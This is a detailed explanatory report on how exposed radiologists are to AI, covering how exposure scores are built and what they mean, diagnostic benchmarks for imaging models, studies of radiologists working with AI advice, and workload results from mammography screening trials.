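5. It treated the two medians as coordinates, and an algorithm sorted the occupations into four clusters: low, moderate, high and very high.

Nordqvist reports in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (2026) that firefighters and dental hygienists are in the low exposure category, while web developers, customer service representatives and personal financial advisors are in the very high one. According to TechInformed, the very high category has 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total.

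Taking the median strongly affects radiologists' scores. If the GPT-4 ratings resemble the human ones, and radiologists rank at 0, 50 and 90 on the narrow, middle and wide weightings, the six ranks are 0, 0, 50, 50, 90 and 90, and their median is 50. Only the 90 is a published figure, and the 50 is a guess. The median would be the same if the 90 were any other rank above 50. When an occupation's rank rises with each wider weighting, the median tends to be close to its rank on the middle weighting.

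BLS combines the three theoretical measures by taking the median of their ranks, which similarly limits the influence of Felten's, the measure most likely to register a breakthrough in image recognition. The median is the middle of the three ranks, so Felten's can change it only slightly if Eloundou's and Eisfeldt's are close together, as two versions of the same test should be. For example, if the ranks are 50, 55 and 95, with Felten's the highest, the median is 55. It would still be 55 if Felten's rank were 60.

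The usage coordinate is the median of two percentiles, which is the same as their average. Radiologists are at about the 47th percentile on Microsoft's measure, so even if they ranked first on Anthropic's, their usage coordinate would be only about 74. Technologists are at the 31st, so theirs would be at most about 66. These figures are approximate because Singulariki ranks a slightly different set of occupations. The scores on the career pages aren't enough to work out either occupation's category, because the boundaries depend on where all 831 occupations lie. Readers can find the category in the BLS data file.

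BLS has also used exposure scores to decide where to look for effects of AI on employment. According to BLS slides, the search started with Felten's scores and later added Eloundou's. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists computing, media, business administration and legal work as the areas where BLS expects most of the changes, and does not list health care. The omission is weak evidence that radiologists are safe, because a search guided by language-based scores would tend to miss them, although BLS says its research also considered image and video generation.

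### What the measures miss when the job is looking at images

BLS states that most of the sources for its categories focus on language and do not include the generation of images or video. Software that *interprets* images matters more for radiologists, and most of the five measures cover it indirectly or not at all.

A radiologist's exposure score could depend heavily on which types of AI the measure covers. Suppose, as a rough example, that out of every 100 hours, a radiologist spends 35 looking at images, 15 writing reports, 12 communicating with colleagues and patients, and 38 on everything else. A measure that counts only language work as exposed would give 27 percent, while one that also counts image reading would give 62 percent.

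The Artificial Intelligence Impact measure, which does not centre on language, gives very different rankings. Radiologists are the 16th most affected occupation, behind cardiovascular technologists (first), nuclear medicine technologists (third) and MRI technologists (fifth). By contrast, technologists score lower than radiologists on both of the measures for which Singulariki ranks the two. Proofreaders and insurance underwriters are among the 20 least affected occupations on the Artificial Intelligence Impact measure, whereas Microsoft's usage data, as Broady and colleagues describe them, put writing and editing among the occupations where AI applies most.

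The Impact measure still isn't a good guide to radiology. Its top 20 also includes machinists, security guards and industrial truck operators, so it seems to give high scores to jobs that involve monitoring signals or running machines. It doesn't measure how well software finds a lung nodule. Still, the contrast shows how much a radiologist's rank depends on which type of AI the researchers considered.

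BLS also warns that the theoretical measures assume AI capabilities from no later than mid-2023, and its table dates Felten's data to 2020. OpenAI first let the public show images to GPT-4 in the autumn of 2023, and leading general-purpose models now routinely accept images. Raters who repeated Eloundou's exercise today might well move image reading from "needs extra software" to "a model alone could do it". This would greatly raise radiologists' score on the narrowest weighting, while the score on the widest would stay at its maximum of 1.0.

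Finally, all five measures treat a job as a set of independent tasks. Suppose a CT scan takes six minutes of looking at the images, two of comparing them with older scans and two of dictation. If a tool drafts the report and cuts dictation to one minute, a task-by-task score would count a minute saved. But if the radiologist needs an extra minute to check the draft against the images, the read still takes ten minutes. Interactions between tasks can also save time, since software that took over phone calls would mean fewer interruptions to reading.

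Some economists think such links between tasks could delay any effect on employment. Massenkoff and McCrory cite work by Gans and Avi Goldfarb on jobs in which the value of the result depends on every step going well. Employment in those jobs might change only once AI has reached all the tasks. Radiology probably fits this description better than most occupations, since one missed finding can make an otherwise good report useless. If so, even an accurate average exposure score would be of little use for predicting employment until it came close to 100 percent.

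### How to read an exposure score

**A percentile shows how an occupation ranks, not how much of its work AI can do.** Radiologists are at the 90th percentile on Eloundou's widest weighting, which means that about 90 percent of occupations score lower. It does not mean that AI "can do 90 percent of a radiologist's job." Radiologists' score is 1.0, or 100 percent of tasks. Technologists score 0.8, or 80 percent of tasks, but rank only at the 60th percentile because many other occupations also score highly. On Microsoft's measure, a score of about 0.1 is enough for the 47th percentile. A percentile can also move when nothing about the job has changed. If AI gets much better at accounting, accountants overtake other occupations, whose percentiles then fall.

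**The measures define exposure differently.** Eloundou's measure gives a task a score of 1 if raters expected AI to at least halve the time it takes. A score of 1 doesn't mean AI would save all of that time, and nobody timed the work to check the estimates. Anthropic's measure counts a task if people use Claude for it, however much time that saves. Neither score can be used as *s* in the formula.

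Counting every task equally distorts radiologists' scores, as the O*NET list showed. Anthropic weights tasks by time instead, but the time estimates it uses cover hundreds of occupations at once.

**Exposure is better reported as a range than as a single score.** Michelle Yin, who directs a research lab at Northwestern University, argues for ranges in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* because no single score is stable enough to guide decisions about training. For radiologists, the range is 0 to 100 percent of tasks on Eloundou's three weightings, and the 47th to the 90th percentile on the ranked measures. Nordqvist reports that when the Budget Lab at Yale compared seven measures, they agreed closely that plumbers have little exposure but disagreed more about highly exposed jobs. Averages over many occupations are steadier, so a measure that is unreliable for one profession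 can still be good enough for studying the whole economy. EIG (2025), a Washington research group, found much the same employment results whichever of five measures it used.

**Exposure scores are not job forecasts.** BLS states that its categories do not predict employment, wages, productivity or adoption, and do not separate automation from augmentation. Exposure scores have not tracked past employment consistently either. Broady and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2024 employment grew in occupations that scored high on Microsoft's measure, while occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as risky did worse than those they rated as safe. Massenkoff and McCrory compared their scores with the government's ten-year projections and found that each 10 points of observed exposure went with 0.6 points less projected growth. At that rate, radiologists' 19.9 percent would correspond to about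 1.2 points less growth over a decade than in an occupation with no observed exposure.

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), published by OpenAI, calls exposure alone "too blunt" to show which jobs AI will disrupt first. It adds three questions: whether a person must still do part of the work, whether lower costs would bring in more customers, and whether people already use AI for these tasks. Court reporters rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but in most places the law still requires a person to certify each transcript. A radiologist's signature on a report serves much the same purpose, and exposure scores don't measure how long that requirement will last.

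## Test how accurately AI reads images, alone and with a radiologist

To measure how accurately software reads scans, researchers give it scans with known diagnoses and count its mistakes. Exposure scores don't measure this. In 2026, specialised software beat most radiologists on some of these tests. General-purpose models came close to radiologists in accuracy on one set of hard cases but expressed too much confidence in their wrong answers. In studies, radiologists who receive AI advice often do slightly better, though in one large experiment they did no better on average.

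### Sensitivity, specificity and the area under the curve

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. When a test flags a patient, the radiologist wants to know how likely that patient is to have the disease. This is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who have the disease, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is.

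Suppose 10,000 women attend breast screening, 60 of them have cancer, and the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags | 54 | 994 | 1,048 |
| Software clears | 6 | 8,946 | 8,952 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Only 54 of the 1,048 flags are right, a positive predictive value of about 5 percent. There are about 166 healthy women for every woman with cancer, so even a modest error rate among healthy women produces far more false flags than there are cancers. If software with the same error rates checked 10,000 emergency patients for broken bones, and 3,000 of them had one, it would raise 2,700 correct flags and 700 false ones, so 79 percent of its flags would be right.

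Raising specificity to 97 percent would cut the software's false flags in the screening example from 994 to 298, but 85 percent of all its flags would still be false. The software is much more reliable when it clears women, since only about 1 in 1,500 of those it clears has cancer. Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure here, because software that cleared every woman would be right 99.4 percent of the time.

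Most software gives each image a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but also flags more healthy people. The *area under the curve* (AUC, also written AUROC) summarises performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect.

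A good AUC doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) compared how well five models ranked MRI scans by how badly the patient's movement had blurred them. MedGemma, a small model tuned on medical data, did best, with an AUC of 0.821. But when it had to label the scans, it called 92.7 percent of them "severe", so anyone acting on the labels would have repeated nearly every scan.

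Researchers also have to decide what counts as the right answer. A biopsy is the best evidence for most cancers, and a CT scan can settle whether a bone on an X-ray is broken. Many findings on a chest X-ray have no such test, so researchers ask a panel of experts, and "accuracy" then means agreement with the panel.

### Tools that look for one thing

Fracture detection is one of the most heavily studied uses of AI in radiology. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports sensitivities of 87 to 92 percent and specificities of 83 to 89 percent for commercial fracture tools used alone. In one emergency department sample, a tool found 87.5 percent of fractures and an expert radiologist found 77.1 percent, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

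The tools did worse on less obvious injuries. They found as few as 68 percent of radial condyle fractures (at the elbow), 60 percent of dislocations and 25 percent of joint effusions (fluid that can be a sign of a hidden fracture). Results also depended on the reference standard. When researchers used CT to establish which bones were broken, a radiologist had higher sensitivity than the software (92 versus 82 percent) and higher specificity (88 versus 69 percent).

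Whether software outperforms human readers on chest X-rays depends on who the readers are. In one comparison in the same review, software working alone found 64 percent of abnormalities, emergency physicians 49 percent and an expert radiologist 84 percent. A hospital might reasonably want that software if it has no radiologist on duty at night, but would gain much less from it otherwise. In a simulated reading study, by contrast, an algorithm detected 95 percent of critical findings, compared with 84 percent for radiologists.

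Some newer tools look for disease on scans that radiologists don't normally use to find it. COCA, developed at Alibaba's research arm, the DAMO Academy, looks for colorectal cancer on CT scans taken without contrast dye, often for unrelated reasons. Its real-world sensitivity was 86.6 to 88.2 percent, according to AJMC's *AI Model Flags Colorectal Cancer on Routine Noncontrast CT Scans* (2026). 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese account of the programme, reports that COCA found five cancers that physicians had missed among 27,433 people, and that PANDA, an earlier DAMO tool for pancreatic cancer, found 31 missed lesions among 20,530 people.

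These tools could save lives, but they don't replace any work radiologists already do. Radiologists hardly ever looked for pancreatic cancer on scans without contrast because the tumour is almost invisible on them. A tool that finds it adds a task, and somebody has to follow up every flag, including the false ones.

### Models that read a whole scan

Covering a whole scan with single-purpose tools would be very slow, because each DAMO tool took two or three years to build. Zhang Jianpeng, an algorithm specialist there, asked in comments to 新智元 whether they would ever finish in a lifetime at that speed. His colleagues built RADAR to address this problem, and *Science* published the work in September 2026.

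RADAR reads contrast-enhanced CT scans of the abdomen and covers 146 findings in 18 organs and other structures. Its developers trained it on more than 400,000 scans and radiologists' existing reports on them, so nobody had to outline tumours by hand, according to the developers' summary, *RADAR*. Earlier attempts to match whole scans with whole reports did poorly because a small lesion gets lost among hundreds of mostly normal images. RADAR first locates each organ, then matches that part of the scan with the sentences about it. To look for a finding, it checks whether the organ's image is closer to a description of the finding or to a description of its absence.

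RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 across 39,160 examinations, about 0.895 at eight other medical centres, and 0.904 on 27,267 emergency scans covering 17 urgent conditions. The developers also compared RADAR with 26 radiologists from 14 institutions on the same 300 patients. According to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report, it did better than all 15 junior radiologists and eight of the 11 senior ones.

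This is the best evidence so far that one model can match specialists across most of a difficult examination, but RADAR still falls short of a finished read. If the scores of sick and healthy patients follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.913 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 61 percent at a specificity of 95 percent. At 95 percent specificity for each finding, a healthy patient would get about seven false positives on average, because the model checks for 146 findings. The developers could set stricter thresholds for rare findings, but then the model would miss more of them. Radiologists face the same trade-off, and RADAR seems to handle it about as well as most of them.

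Stanford's Merlin takes a similar approach. Its developers trained it on about 15,000 CT scans, along with radiology reports and diagnosis codes from patients' records, and tested it on 752 tasks, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*. The tasks ranged from recognising findings to predicting diseases years ahead. The press summary *One AI Model, 750 Tasks* (2026) reports that Merlin beat specialist tools. Radiologists don't do many of these tasks when they read a scan, so the number of tasks can't be converted into a share of their job.

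### General-purpose models on radiology cases

General-purpose models matter for employment because one product could, in principle, handle every modality. The most cited benchmark is *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. On the 50 difficult cases in its first version, board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83 percent correctly, trainees 45 percent, and the best model, GPT-5, 30 percent. Two months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 51 percent and became the first general-purpose model to outscore the trainees, as CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reports.

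The second version, from 2026, has 200 cases and requires a confidence rating with each answer. A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer given with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

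A reader who answered every case with full confidence would need to get about 75 percent right to match the radiologists' score and about 69 percent to match Claude Fable 5's. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy of the models, nearly matching the radiologists. So the models had mostly caught up on diagnosis but were worse at indicating when a diagnosis was wrong, which matters a great deal if no radiologist will check the answer. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more cases. The leading models that The Decoder names predate the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 generations, so the gap may well be smaller now.

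*The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) covers models built for quick decisions, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions ("System 1" is psychologists' term for fast, intuitive judgement). On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 0.97 at identifying a vertebra and 0.95 at detecting pneumonia in children, but only 0.73 on general chest X-ray findings and 0.65 on whether lines and tubes were in the right place, where the other three models scored about 0.8. A misplaced breathing tube is an emergency, so 0.65 is a poor result. Slower GPT-6 models, which reason before answering, might do better.

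Results also vary a lot between tests. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) includes 679 radiology cases, of which GPT-5 got 31 percent right and Gemini 3 Pro 22 percent. GPT-5 scored almost the same on the first RadLE, but Gemini scored more than twice as high there and ranked above GPT-5. The first RadLE has 50 hard cases from one laboratory, so its ranking isn't very stable.

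Scores on public test questions may also overstate the models' accuracy, since the questions can end up in their training data. The data company Mercor wrote 200 new questions in the style of a public set of medical image questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5 percent on the public set and 64.7 percent on the new one, and Claude Opus 5 fell from 79.8 to 64.1 percent. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had the highest public score of the models listed, fell by nearly 21 points. Some of the drop may be because the new questions are harder.

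A more basic weakness is reading the image itself. The open model Gemma 4 had an AUC of 0.942 when it worked from the written reports in a collection of chest CTs, and 0.732 from the scans themselves. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) shows that a model can also give a right answer without using the picture. Some questions are easy to guess from their wording or from how common a disease is.

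*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) removed the slices of a brain MRI needed to tell a tumour that began in the brain from one that had spread there, to test whether models would decline to name a type. A neuroradiologist who looked at 30 of these incomplete sequences answered "unsure" every time. Even with explicit guidance on abstaining, models named a tumour type in 20 percent of the contrast-enhanced sequences.

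Google DeepMind researchers found the same weakness outside medicine. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), 73 percent of the models' wrong answers on simple everyday tasks were on questions of visual perception, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph. More time to reason helped the models much less on these questions than on text questions.

Training on medical images helps. A model trained on one hospital system's brain scans outperformed GPT-5, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026). Public training data includes few such scans, partly because a head CT or MRI can reveal the patient's face. The company behind Harrison.Rad, a specialised radiology model, tested models on mock versions of the FRCR, the British specialist examination for radiologists. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*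 (2026) states that no general-purpose model passed any sheet. The company has an interest in that result, and it estimated the pass marks for one of the two formats itself.

### Why a good test result may not carry over to the clinic

Researchers rarely test software on an ordinary day's cases. They usually add cases with disease, because a random sample would contain too few. If the added cases are otherwise typical, this leaves sensitivity and specificity roughly unchanged but greatly raises the share of flags that are correct, as the screening example showed. Often the test cases aren't typical. Every X-ray in the newer format of the mock FRCR is abnormal, so that test can't show how often a model would report a problem on a normal one. RadLE's cases are much harder than most that a radiologist sees, so a low score there doesn't prove that a model would fail on routine work.

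Hospitals also differ in their scanners, protocols and patients, and software can learn cues that predict disease at one hospital but not at others. For example, if the sickest patients in the training data had their X-rays in bed with a portable machine, the software may treat signs of a portable X-ray as signs of disease. RADAR's average score fell only slightly at eight outside centres, from 0.913 to about 0.895, which is reassuring. But each centre supplied cases for only 68 to 136 of the 146 findings, so the two averages don't cover exactly the same findings. An average can also hide poor performance at one centre or on one finding.

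Most tests show the software a single exam, without the patient's earlier scans. Those scans matter because a lung nodule that hasn't changed in five years is probably harmless, while one that has doubled in six months may well be cancer. In *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026), the best existing model correctly answered 45 percent of questions about abnormalities when it had to compare chest CTs, and a model built for comparison correctly answered 69 percent.

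The test also left out the patient's history. RADAR and the 26 radiologists judged only CT images, whereas a radiologist at work would also know why the physician ordered the scan and what the blood tests showed. A test on images alone therefore probably understates what radiologists can do.

Accuracy is hardest to measure for rare findings. One lung cancer study in the systematic review had only 10 cancers. If software finds nine of ten cancers, its sensitivity is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55 percent to nearly 100. To narrow that range, researchers need hundreds of cases of each disease, which for an uncommon disease may mean collecting scans from dozens of hospitals. Radiologists look for many uncommon diseases, but an average accuracy figure mostly reflects the diseases for which researchers could find enough cases.

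### What happens when radiologists get AI advice

If software and radiologists make different mistakes, the two together should do better than either alone. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this on chest X-rays. The study first became known for its results on 140 radiologists, but the August 2026 version covers 227, all of whom read scans remotely for teleradiology companies.

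The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with AI predictions added, with the patient's history added, and with both added. The history included the referring physician's reason for the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was a 2019 image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays. Both the AI and the radiologists gave a probability for each possible finding, and Agarwal and colleagues compared these probabilities with the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

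The experiment had three versions, because each has a flaw that another avoids. In the first, each radiologist saw different patients in each condition. In the second, each radiologist judged the same patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between conditions so that they would forget the cases. In the third, radiologists judged each patient first without AI and then with it.

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. On average, radiologists became more accurate when given the patient's history but not when given the AI's predictions, because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with AI when its predictions were very confident and worse when its predictions were uncertain. AI also helped them when they were unsure and hurt them when they were already confident.

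The radiologists moved their probabilities towards the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that they gave those predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own reading, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

A made-up example shows how the two errors interact. Suppose 20 percent of similar patients have pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies those odds by six, to 6 to 4, or a 60 percent chance. The AI's prediction is evidence as strong as the shadow.

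- If the AI has picked up something separate, the radiologist should multiply by six again. The odds become 36 to 4, or 90 percent.
- If the AI has only seen the same shadow, its prediction adds nothing, and the radiologist should stay at 60 percent.
- A radiologist who treats the AI as independent but gives it half its proper weight multiplies by the square root of six instead, and ends up at about 79 percent.

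So 79 percent is too low in the first case and too high in the second. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if radiologists' only mistake were giving the AI too little weight, its advice would still improve their diagnoses, though by less than it could. The losses come from radiologists counting the same evidence twice.

They then worked out who should handle each patient, weighing accuracy against the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients the best choice was the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely the two together. If radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own information correctly, the pair would be the best choice for many more patients. The results suggest that having a physician look at the AI's prediction is not automatically safer than letting the software decide the cases where its confidence is high. But the analysis covers separate findings on chest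 X-rays, not the reading of a whole X-ray.

The experiment has other limits. The radiologists read old cases through an unfamiliar website, with no patient at risk. The AI dates from 2019, and a more accurate model might help more. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with five specialists, although the main results held up when they defined the standard in other ways.

### Who benefits from the advice

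Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed the 140 radiologists from the first two versions of the experiment, who read 324 cases for 15 findings. They measured error as the distance between the probability a radiologist gave and the panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With AI, one radiologist's error fell by 1.4 points and another's rose by 1.3. The effects were larger for judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, ranging from a 5.6-point fall in error to an 8.9-point rise.

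Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI tools before did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Contrary to a common assumption, radiologists who were less accurate on their own did not reliably gain more either.

That last result depends on measuring skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. Someone who has bad luck with one set of cases will usually do better on the next, with or without AI, so measuring both on the same cases makes the weakest readers appear to gain the most. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between low skill and benefit when they used the same cases, but it was no longer statistically significant when they used separate sets. Earlier claims that AI mainly helps weaker readers may rest partly on this mistake.

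### Studies that found a clear gain

Other studies have found that AI helps radiologists. With RADAR's prompts, the 26 radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10 percent, and some junior radiologists with AI were more sensitive than senior ones. In a multicentre study covered by the systematic review, radiologists using fracture software were right 97.6 percent of the time, more often than either of the two products alone (92.2 and 92.7 percent).

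Manufacturers that apply for approval in Japan often submit studies of how physicians perform with and without their product, and *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* collects the results. In one study, 20 physicians looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 200 cases, and their score rose from 0.717 to 0.751 with AI. In another, 18 physicians looked for nodules in 320 cases, and their AUC rose from 0.709 to 0.769. The gains are consistent but modest, and hospitals would probably see smaller ones, since a company would be unlikely to submit a study in which its product failed to help. Between a fifth and a quarter of the cases in these two studies had the disease, far more than in routine work.

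In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 chest X-rays without AI and then another 50 with it, and their average score rose from 597 to 619. But everyone used AI second, and on different X-rays, so practice or easier cases could explain some of the rise. The designs in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment guard against this.

The type of advice may explain part of the disagreement. When a tool marks a possible aneurysm, the radiologist can look at that spot and decide whether it is real. When a tool gives only a 40 percent chance of some opacity in the lungs, the radiologist has no particular spot to check and has to weigh the number against a judgement already made. Agarwal and colleagues gave only probabilities, while RADAR shows a heat map of suspicious areas. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of advice using the same software and readers, so this explanation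 remains a guess.

### Accepting wrong answers, and losing the skill to notice them

Radiologists can give AI too little weight on average and still be misled by it, because they shift their judgment partway towards its prediction whether it is right or wrong. Yu and colleagues found that the larger the AI's error, the less the AI helped radiologists. When its predictions were inaccurate, radiologists performed worse across all findings combined and on half of the individual findings.

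*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's answer against one's own better judgement. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes a typical case, in which the software marks a harmless spot and a trainee looks at it harder than usual, then starts to adopt the software's interpretation. Models that give wrong diagnoses with full confidence, as many did on RadLE, are especially likely to cause this bias, because confidence is one of the few cues radiologists have for deciding when to overrule a model.

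Physicians can also come to depend on AI over time. Xiao Wenbo, who heads the radiology department at the Zhejiang hospital that helped to develop RADAR, told 新智元 that junior physicians can write nearly senior-level reports with AI but drop back to junior level without it. The Decoder cites a Polish observational study in which physicians found precancerous lesions in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before they began using AI regularly, and in 22.4 percent of those they performed without it afterwards. These physicians were not radiologists, and an observational study can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

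Trainees may never acquire the skill. Beger, Korchi and Agten call this "never-skilling" in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) and distinguish it from "mis-skilling", in which trainees learn to repeat the software's mistakes. They consider it an open question whether either will happen in radiology.

Wu and Xiao both recommend that physicians read the scan themselves before they see the AI's answer. The main argument for this is training. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the order of reading made no detectable difference to the quality of the diagnosis, so hospitals have little reason to expect the rule to prevent harm from wrong AI advice. Reading the whole scan unaided first also gives up much of the time that the software might have saved.

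## Measure how much radiologist time the tools save

The best evidence on how much radiologist time AI can save comes from breast screening. In a Swedish randomised trial, radiologists using AI did 44 percent fewer readings than those without it and found more cancers. But most published savings are measured in readings, and the saving in hours is usually smaller because AI tends to remove the quickest readings and somebody has to deal with its false alarms. There is much less evidence on time for other types of scan, and many of the figures people use are assumptions.

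### Sweden's randomised trial

European screening programmes use double reading because the second radiologist catches some cancers that the first one missed. Lång, Larsson and colleagues (2023) cite a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings, which take about 26 hours at the 41 seconds per reading that Norway's programme logged. The second reading is so an obvious place to look for savings.

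The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, Transpara software gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest, calibrated so that about a tenth of mammograms got each score. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 or higher, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to turn on the marks only after examining the mammogram themselves.

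In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists did 61,248 readings for the 53,043 women in the AI group, 44.2 percent fewer than the 109,692 they did for the 52,872 women in the other group. Nearly all of that saving comes from the trial's design. If nine tenths of women get one reading and a tenth get two, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which is 45 percent fewer. The open question was whether radiologists could skip those readings without missing cancers.

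Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. With AI, they recalled slightly more women for further tests (1,110 compared with 1,027). Almost the same number of recalled women in each group did not have cancer (772 and 765), so nearly all the extra recalls were of women with cancer.

The number of interval cancers is a better test of whether radiologists missed fewer cancers than the number found at screening. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings in women whose last mammogram seemed clear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which gives the trial's final results, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65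 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher with AI, and the top of the confidence interval is just within that limit. This is good evidence that the skipped readings did little or no harm, but the trial was too small to show that AI reduced interval cancers.

The researchers counted readings but did not time them. Radiologists in the AI group had scores and marks to consider, and they knew when no colleague would read the mammogram after them, so they might have read more slowly. If each reading took 25 percent longer with AI, it would save about 30 percent of reading time instead of 44 percent. Readings would have to take about 80 percent longer to cancel the saving, which seems unlikely.

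### Replacing the second reader in Britain

A simpler arrangement is to let software do the second reading of every mammogram. Warren, Venton and colleagues tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), using Google's software on old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres. They combined the first reader's original decision with the software's, then had 22 readers settle the cases that needed a joint decision, a step British programmes call arbitration. The study was retrospective, so no woman's care depended on the software, although Beger and colleagues describe it as a trial.

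People did 46 percent fewer screen readings, and accuracy was about the same as with two human readers. The reduction is less than half because two people would still have to read the 8.7 percent of mammograms that the software could not handle, such as those of women with breast implants.

The 46 percent figure excludes arbitration cases, which rose by 53 percent, from 3,449 to 5,283. Warren and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, and estimated that reading time fell by 36 percent at one centre and 44 percent at the other.

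Both estimates are probably too high. We can reproduce them from the published counts by subtracting the time for the extra arbitrations from the time saved, then dividing by the time spent on screen readings alone. But the centres also spent time on arbitration before they had AI, so the divisor should include that time. Without AI, the second centre had 45,166 readings and 2,558 arbitrations, which together are equivalent to 57,956 readings. With AI, that total falls by the equivalent of 19,748 readings, or 34 percent. The same calculation gives 33 percent at the first centre. Including the mammograms that the software couldn't handle lowers the saving across both centres to about 31 percent.

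*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar result from a larger simulation with the same software at five British screening services, where replacing the second reader would have cut reading time by 32 percent. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reading workload has fallen by 33.5 percent in one Danish region that uses AI routinely.

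In De Vries and colleagues' own study of 10,889 women in Aberdeen, the saving depended on staffing. They compared 17 ways of using AI, partly by running the software live and partly by simulation. In their main version, AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first that a woman didn't need to come back. Staff also reviewed every case that the software flagged but the usual double reading had cleared. This would reduce the number of human readings by 31 percent if one person did each extra review, 25 percent with two people, and 19 percent with three. The study's summary gives the saving as "up to 31%", but Aberdeen used two or three people for each extra review.

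As in Norway, even a large cut in screening reads frees few hours. British screening involves more than 2 million examinations a year, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, and de Vries and colleagues cite an average of 59 seconds per reading. At that rate, 2 million second readings would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 people working 1,600 hours a year, before we subtract the extra arbitration. The true number may be two or three times higher once we count breaks and the time between cases. But some of these readers are specially trained radiographers, not radiologists. Warren and colleagues put the national shortage of radiologists at 30 percent, and software that reads screening mammograms would cover only a small part of that shortage.

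### Timed readings in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study that recorded how long readings took and followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. For each mammogram, the 119 radiologists chose whether to use software that tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal and alerted radiologists when they cleared one it rated highly suspicious. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, so the software didn't remove any readings. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' choices, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without.

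Radiologists using the software spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. This doesn't show that the tag saved time, because a clear mammogram is quicker to read even without a tag. Measuring the time saved would require reading times from radiologists working without AI, which the researchers had no technical means of recording. Some radiologists also used the AI software to read the normal-tagged mammograms one after another, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones.

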